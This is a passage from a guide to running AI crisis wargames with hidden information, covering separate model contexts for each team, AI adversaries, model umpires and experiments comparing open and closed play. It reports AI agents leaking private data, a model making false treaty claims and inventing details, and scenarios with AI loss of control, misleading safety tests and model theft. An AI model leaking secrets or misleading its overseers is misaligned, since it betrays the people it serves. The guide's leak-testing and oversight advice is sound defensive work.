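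Characters can also reveal secrets that they are entitled to know. When AI agents negotiated with each other in *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4 disclosed 56 per cent of its private information even when the instructions specified what was private. In a word game in *SocialGym* (2026), most players share a secret word and try to catch an impostor who doesn't know it. One player, run by GPT-5-mini, explained its suspicions by saying that everyone's clues pointed to "rugby". Caught impostors guessed the word in 63 per cent of games in which someone had named it, and in 15 per cent of the others.

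### A separate context for each team

The most reliable remedy is to keep the secret out of the context of any model that writes for someone who shouldn't know it. When Zhang gave models only what their character could observe, the leak stopped, and the characters could still report everything they were allowed to. A control cell can apply this in six steps:

1. Resolve all the orders in a separate context that contains the full ground truth. Players never see any text from it.
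2. Enter the results in the visibility table as separate facts, each with the teams that learn it and the turn.
3. For each team, have ordinary software copy out only the facts that the team knows, estimates or has just learned.
4. Start a fresh context for each team, give it that list, and ask for a briefing.
5. Check that every statement in the draft comes from the list. A second model can do a first pass using the same list, and a person then reads the draft.
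6. Release all the briefings together and save the lists with the log.

In the example, the lab's list for turn 3 doesn't mention the theft. Even an entry such as "The lab has not noticed the theft" would defeat the purpose of the list by revealing the theft to the drafting model. The list should also give the lab's estimate of its lead over its rival, which is eight months, rather than the true figure of four.

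AI characters need the same treatment. Each one keeps its context from turn to turn so that it remembers what it has learned, but characters on different teams don't share a context. The control cell should also check their public statements, since separate contexts don't stop a character from revealing its own secrets.

Splitting the work among several models isn't enough to protect secrets if the models pass them to each other. *AgentLeak* (2026) compared single AI agents with groups of agents across 1,000 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. Groups leaked private data in 27 per cent of final outputs, compared with 43 per cent for single agents. But when the researchers also counted messages between agents and shared memory, the groups' total exposure was 69 per cent. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the rates may be lower now. Organisers should inspect what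 the rulings model passes to the drafting models as well as the finished briefings.

Organisers can test their system before players arrive by using Zhang's twins. They run the same turn with and without the theft and generate 20 briefings for the lab from each version. If someone who knows about the theft can tell which version each briefing came from more often than chance, the system is leaking information about the theft. With fully separate contexts, the lab's list is identical in both versions, so the briefings can't reveal the theft.

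### George Mason University's AI adversary

Organisers can also stop an AI character from leaking secrets by giving it none. In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a five-turn wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that both sides received the same scenario information, which the organisers had deliberately left incomplete.

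This reproduced uncertainty about the world but gave neither side private intelligence about the other. Russia's covert moves could still have created some private information. The AI, playing Russia, sent underwater vehicles to map weaknesses in undersea cables and presented such operations as deniable. Wolfe doesn't explain whether the NATO players read about these operations in the AI's moves or had to discover them. If they read the full moves, they knew more than a real alliance would.

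A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them, and some mistakes got through. The AI based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 maritime safety convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. The first error could pass for a real Russian bluff, and the AI's legal claims led to a useful debate about how to answer them. But players who treat a model's mistake as enemy deception are analysing a ploy that doesn't exist. Wolfe suggests that the gamemaster check facts before players see them. The gamemaster could also have the AI list its deliberate false claims in a private note to control.

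Wolfe also suggests giving the AI a defined strategic objective that the gamemaster can see throughout. Control could then judge whether each move served that objective. The objective would be secret from the NATO players, so the organisers would have to check that the AI's public statements didn't reveal it.

### Should a model decide outcomes?

Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl helped write *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), a paper on language models in open-ended wargames. In 2026 they objected that a model's rulings become the simulated reality even if nobody can explain them. If a model rules that the lab's security held, the thief didn't get the weights, and every later turn follows from that.

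Human umpires have the same power. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the umpire the dominant player because the umpire controls what everyone else experiences as real. Opacity does more harm in a closed game, where players often can't dispute a ruling because they don't know about it.

Epstein measured how much a model's rulings vary, using an exercise about the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The exercise had produced 378 scripted player actions in nine games. For each action, the player claimed a chance of success, the umpire set a target, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro redo the rulings. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled a 10. The action succeeded under the published rules but failed when Gemini set its own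 target.

When the same model ruled on the same actions a second time, 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes changed if it set the targets freely, but only 3 to 6 per cent changed if it started from the rulebook's target and adjusted it. Four teams that take two actions a turn for six turns need 48 rulings. At Epstein's rates, a rerun would change the outcomes of about seven of them if the model set the targets freely, and one to three if it started from the rulebook's targets.

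Changes like these can alter what an exercise appears to show. Under the published rules, the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games. When a panel of four models made the rulings, the next generation did so in all nine. That finding rested on only 15 rulings. The overall success rate barely changed, so an organiser who checked only that rate would have missed the difference.

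Epstein's test can't show which rulings were right, and it had no human umpires for comparison. People's rulings vary too, as the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* acknowledged. So the results don't show that models are worse than people, but they do support tying a model to written rules.

Other trials support this. In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre let AI play a complete wargame alone. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the story was coherent but the AI made critical procedural errors. Its rulings later improved significantly when it had the rules in a structured format. In a 2026 simulation of a race to AGI, four language models played the companies that had made them, while other models judged their moves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce limits on the companies' resources. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved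 that problem, but ordinary software would have avoided it. The companies always reported their actions truthfully, so the simulation didn't test how judges handle secrets or lies.

The usual reply to Matlin and Riedl's objection is that a person makes the final ruling. The US Army War College did this in an exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, 2025). Faculty gave a language model both teams' plans and private instructions. The model looked for points where the plans collided, recommended outcomes and drafted intelligence reports. Faculty decided the large battles themselves, left the model to estimate the losses, and corrected details it had invented. The article calls human review a critical final step, but it doesn't mention any check for leaks, even though the model had both sides' secrets when it drafted the reports.

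A final human ruling helps only if the person is willing to overrule the model. In the CIA's game, everyone who answered the survey agreed that their AI assistant seemed accurate, and only one of the six players asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. A tired facilitator with eight orders to resolve may be just as trusting. The facilitator can guard against this by writing down their own odds before reading the model's suggestion, then reviewing any order where the two differ widely.

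The facilitator also can't count on the model to identify the difficult cases. Epstein's panel could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 individual rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel also didn't predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. The facilitator should therefore personally make the rulings that will most affect the rest of the game. The model can decide whether a price cut wins customers, but the facilitator should decide whether the rival government gets the weights.

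## Does hidden information make an exercise more useful?

Keeping secrets takes staff time even when software carries the messages, so organisers should know what secrecy adds to the exercise. People who favour closed games say players behave more realistically when information is hidden, while those who favour open games say players learn more when they can see everything. Experiments have tested parts of both claims, but few have been about AI.

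### The case for closed play

Closed games aim for realism. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions*, their players get only the information they could reasonably expect in the real world. By that standard, open games need justifying, because real leaders can't sit in on a rival government's deliberations.

Closed play also spares players from having to feign ignorance. A government player who hasn't heard about the lab's secret model is really suspicious, though perhaps of the wrong team. Closed play keeps players from acting on facts they shouldn't have. In open play, if everyone hears the rival government order the theft of the model, the lab's players may tighten security that same turn without meaning to cheat.

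Hidden information also makes an exercise more useful by letting teams surprise each other. The Naval War College's handbook for its wargame staff quotes Thomas Schelling, who wrote that no person, however clever, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent planning in another room can think of some of those things, and the other team has to respond without having heard the planning.

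The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) applies this thinking to AI. At a symposium in Washington in April 2025, participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have discovered AGI. The organisers concluded that current crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was no plan or manual for any of these events. That is useful to know, but he might have learned it just as easily in an open game, because the lack of a plan did not depend on hidden information.

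### The case for open play

Players in an open game still face uncertainty. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues include as an appendix, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College points out that chess players see the whole board and still don't know each other's strategy. Similarly, players in an open AI exercise can all know what the lab's model can do without knowing whether the lab's chief executive will keep a promise.

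Open play lets experts correct one another. The Latvian attaché in George Mason University's wargame caught the AI's misuse of a treaty because the AI had made its claim in front of everyone. Players can also challenge rulings. Rubel recalls a large game for war college students in which a computer model assessed the moves, and the air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the model gave tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, because that part of the program predated night-vision goggles and infrared imaging. The commanders were right, but if they had suspected a secret enemy air defence system, they might have blamed that and stopped complaining.

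Players also see more decisions in an open game. If four teams each take two actions a turn for six turns, they make 48 decisions. Everyone in an open game can watch all 48, while a player in a closed game sees their own team's 12 and whatever the others do in public. Open games also move faster. In the earlier workload example, a turn with one facilitator lasted 56 minutes, including 12 minutes of private briefings. Without the briefings, a four-hour session has room for five turns instead of four.

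### What have experiments compared?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of open and closed versions of the same AI crisis exercise. There is also very little empirical work on what makes some wargames better than others, as Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) note in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

The format of an exercise may affect its results. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, compares a survey with a wargame called SIGNAL. In the survey, the presence of nuclear weapons tailored for limited use seemed to make escalation more likely. This trend was weaker in the wargame. If moving from a questionnaire to a game can change a result, moving from an open game to a closed one might too.

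*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes three qualities that designers want in a game: analytical utility (the game isolates causes and effects), contextual realism and player engagement. Improving one tends to weaken another, which the paper calls the wargamer's trilemma. Secrets can make a game more realistic and more absorbing, but they make its results harder to interpret. Suppose an AI exercise contains five secrets, including the theft of a model and misleading safety tests, and the government ends up seizing the lab. The theft, the tests or both together may have caused the seizure. The organisers have seen only one of the 32 versions of the game that are possible if each secret can be present or absent.

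The International Crisis War Game, which Schneider and colleagues ran for 580 players in 115 teams, takes the opposite approach. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and stop it from launching, and whether it had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour could do the same to it. Every team received a handout on each, so teams without an exploit learned that they had none. All teams then faced the same two scenarios, the second much more violent than the first.

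| Team's briefing | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only teams with an exploit launched nuclear attacks. If the four groups were about the same size, the percentages imply that roughly nine teams did so. If the exploit made no difference, each of those nine teams would have had an even chance of having one, and the chance that all nine did would be about 1 in 500. The result for nuclear alerts is weaker, because luck could fairly easily produce a gap of roughly 23 teams with an exploit to 16 without.

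You can't tell from a single game full of secrets why a team acted as it did. If one team with an exploit had launched a nuclear attack, the cause might have been the exploit, a reckless player or a confusing map. The researchers changed only the briefing and repeated the game many times, so those other causes should have affected all the groups about equally.

The two handouts in the same design described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, uncertain language, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, slightly over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Reddie and colleagues saw something similar in SIGNAL, where players treated a large unlabelled country at the top of the map as Russia. Players fill gaps in a briefing with what they already believe, so a designer who leaves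 something out can't assume players will treat it as unknown.

Reddie and colleagues place the International Crisis War Game close to the analytical corner of their trilemma. Players face no live opponent, and their actions in the first scenario don't affect the second, which may make them less engaged. In Island Intercept, by contrast, players represent the United States and China, use cards that describe their cyber capabilities, and wait for an umpire to roll dice. This is more engaging, but players may act out caricatures of the two governments, and the wording on the cards may influence their choices.

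Two experiments have varied what players know about AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment in which 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played a crisis between fictional nuclear powers. Groups in different rooms had the same information, except that one version of the intelligence estimate described the rival's AI capabilities and the other left them unknown. The rival escalated according to a script, which the players didn't know.

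Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference, including those of how players combined diplomacy with force, which parts of the rival's military network they targeted and how they rated the risk of nuclear war. The exception was in the third round, after the rival had struck satellites, radars and airfields, when players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities chose a more aggressive conventional response. This is the closest evidence there is on hidden AI capabilities, but it is weak. The report gives the results of at least six comparisons, and six independent tests have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Players who discuss a crisis in the same room also influence each other, so 29 players provide fewer than 29 independent observations.

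In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues simulated a Taiwan Strait crisis with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They randomly told teams that a new AI weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew had good or poor training. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. In the next move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo, and this difference did change the teams' choices.

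The experiment had only about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, so it could have missed a modest effect of accuracy or training. It still suggests a simple test for designers. Before hiding a fact behind separate rooms and sealed orders, they can give two test groups opposite versions of it and see whether anyone acts differently. If nobody does, keeping the fact secret isn't worth a facilitator's time.

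Hidden information doesn't push players in a consistent direction either. CSIS's players became more aggressive when they lacked information about the rival's AI. In the International Crisis War Game, teams unsure whether their own nuclear command system would work mostly said that this made them more cautious, while teams confident in the exploit tended to be more aggressive. An organiser who hides facts to make a crisis more tense may therefore make it calmer.

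All three experiments tested the content of a briefing, and none included a rival team, so they can't show what secrecy between teams adds. A direct test would run the same AI scenario with and without that secrecy, keeping the roles and starting facts the same. Suppose 30 per cent of open sessions and 60 per cent of closed ones end in a military attack. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference, organisers would need about 42 sessions of each type, or 84 in total. That is nearly twice the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, although RAND has run hundreds of its shorter exercises.

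### Do players only respond to what control reveals?

The most serious objection to closed games is that the control cell decides what players know and then reports their actions as a finding. As in the earlier informant example, a government may mobilise after a single report only because the organisers made the informant so reliable. An article in Lawfare warns that a white cell's rulings could even steer a game towards a conclusion its sponsor wants, such as the need for a particular programme.

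Rubel's version of the objection applies even without bad intent. In many military games, the umpires tell a commander how many forces remain and where they are, but have no time to explain why an attack failed. If the commander asks, they tell him not to get "into the tactical weeds". He then plans his next move without information that a real commander would have. Rubel calls this "most definitely not a valid simulation of the fog of war", because nobody designed the gap and it serves no objective of the game.

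In one large game Rubel describes, commanders shared a computer display of the battlefield. The umpires fell behind, so enemy units that the commanders had destroyed stayed on the screen, even though text messages reported the losses. The commanders stopped trusting the display altogether. An analyst who didn't know about the backlog could have concluded that commanders distrust shared displays in general, when these commanders distrusted this one because it was wrong.

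A related problem arises when umpires skip ahead in time to the part that interests them, as they did at MIT in 1960, because they have to assume what the players would have decided in between. Rubel says the game then becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires".

Organisers of open games also shape behaviour when they choose the scenario, the roles and the starting facts. But players can object only to the choices they see, so organisers of a closed game have to keep evidence that lets other people check the hidden ones afterwards.

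That evidence includes a record of what players believed on each turn. CSIS had its players rate the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6 in every round. In the simulated nuclear crises that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses, the researcher made AI models reflect, forecast and then act in separate steps, and human players can follow the same order. Before a team writes its orders, each member privately notes how likely they think each important fact is to be true and what they expect the other teams to do next. Recording these beliefs only at the end risks losing them. Stephen Downes-Martin estimates that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone records it immediately.

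The questions players answer can give secrets away. If the lab's leaders have to estimate how likely it is that someone has stolen their model, they will start looking for a thief. The organisers can hide the secret by giving every team the same list of questions every turn and including several events that never happen, such as a fire at a data centre or a senior researcher leaving for a rival.

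Belief records show whether a decision made sense given the briefing, but not whether another reasonable briefing would have led to the same decision. To test that, the organisers have to repeat the game with different hidden facts. They could include the theft in the AI scenario for some groups and omit it for others, keeping everything else the same. If governments seize the lab about equally often in both versions, the theft isn't the reason they seize it.

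Organisers can also publish the visibility table and the control cell's log of rulings. A reader can then see that the government learned of the theft on turn 4 and ask why it took two months. Rubel likewise wants umpires to record their major assumptions, so that analysts can refuse to draw conclusions from a result that rests on a bad assumption. Publication would spoil the scenario for future players, so it should wait until after the last session.

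With these records, the objection is much weaker when applied to comparisons between groups. It still applies to a single closed game that organisers present as a forecast of what governments will do. Repeating that game with the same hidden facts wouldn't help much, because every group would respond to the same choices by the control cell.

### How does a debrief compare beliefs with the truth?

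Debriefs often become a round of opinions and feelings about the game, which Weuve and colleagues warn isn't enough for analysis. Belief sheets provide firmer evidence, provided that the facilitator collects the last ones before revealing any secrets. Otherwise, many players who learn about the theft will remember having suspected it, even if they hadn't.

The facilitator then goes through the game turn by turn, comparing the ground truth with what each player believed and with what a careful reader of the same briefing would have believed. Including the careful reader lets the facilitator separate the control cell's influence from the player's judgement.

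In the earlier example, the report from the government's informant should raise the government's estimate of a breakthrough from 30 to 60 per cent. Suppose a player writes down 85 per cent, then learns in the debrief that there was no breakthrough. Of the 85-point error, 60 points came from the starting estimate and the false report, both of which the control cell supplied. The player added only the other 25.

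Even those 25 points may not be a mistake. If the player's sheet from the previous turn shows that they already put the chance at 60 per cent, the same report should have raised their estimate to 84, so they read it almost perfectly. The facilitator should ask where the 60 came from, since it may reflect a corridor conversation that nobody else knew about. Without the earlier sheet, the facilitator would have wrongly criticised how the player read the report.

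The sheets also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about risk. If two players both write 60 per cent and one wants to mobilise while the other wants to wait, better intelligence about the present wouldn't necessarily make them agree. Individual answers matter because a team's written plan hides dissent. Schneider and colleagues surveyed players separately after each scenario. One player, whose team's plan alone would have suggested that everyone favoured restraint, reported having been "overruled and impeached" as head of the executive for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

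Finally, the facilitator can ask players which decisions they would have changed if they had known the truth. Hindsight will bias their answers, but a secret that nobody mentions is a good candidate to cut from the next exercise.

### How much secrecy does each purpose need?

The Naval War College distinguishes between games for analysis, education and practice, and an organiser's choice among them largely determines how much information to hide.

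A group rehearsing a plan should start with an open game, because letting everyone interrupt is the fastest way to find missing phone numbers, unclear authority and steps that take too long. For example, if a lab plans to report a serious incident to the government within 72 hours, the players can go through the plan together and ask who makes the call. They can then repeat the exercise, this time hiding only the incident from the government's players until the lab tells them about it. The repeat shows whether the warning gets through and whether the government understands it, while adding more secrets would mostly test how well the facilitator manages them.

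Teaching also works best with few secrets, because beginners already have to learn their roles, the rules and the subject. An open game lets them learn from every team's decisions, which suits a lesson on how AI development might affect different countries. A lesson on judging evidence needs some hidden information, but one fact is enough. For example, the organisers could hide a model's disposition and give players a safety test that sometimes misses it, with known error rates. If time is short, the organisers should cut a turn rather than the debrief, because students who never learn the truth may leave more confident in a mistaken belief.

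The best reason to run a closed game with opposing teams is to explore strategy. The organisers want moves they wouldn't have thought of, and players are more likely to try a bluff, a secret alliance or a quiet build-up if it could work. The results are ideas to investigate. How often players deceive their allies in a game is weak evidence of how often real governments would.

To test a hypothesis, organisers should hide as little as possible and vary one fact between randomly assigned groups. For example, to learn whether governments are more likely to seize a lab when they think a foreign power has stolen its model, organisers could give every group the same scripted events and the same briefing, apart from one paragraph about the theft. Players don't need rival teams or secret orders, and the facilitator shouldn't improvise. The game will be less exciting than a closed one, and it won't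 show how a real lab would respond to the threat of seizure. Reddie and colleagues suggest pairing this kind of game with evidence from real events, and more engaging games with surveys or simulations. An organiser with enough sessions could use a closed game to find a surprising strategy, then run a plainer game with many more groups to test what triggers it.
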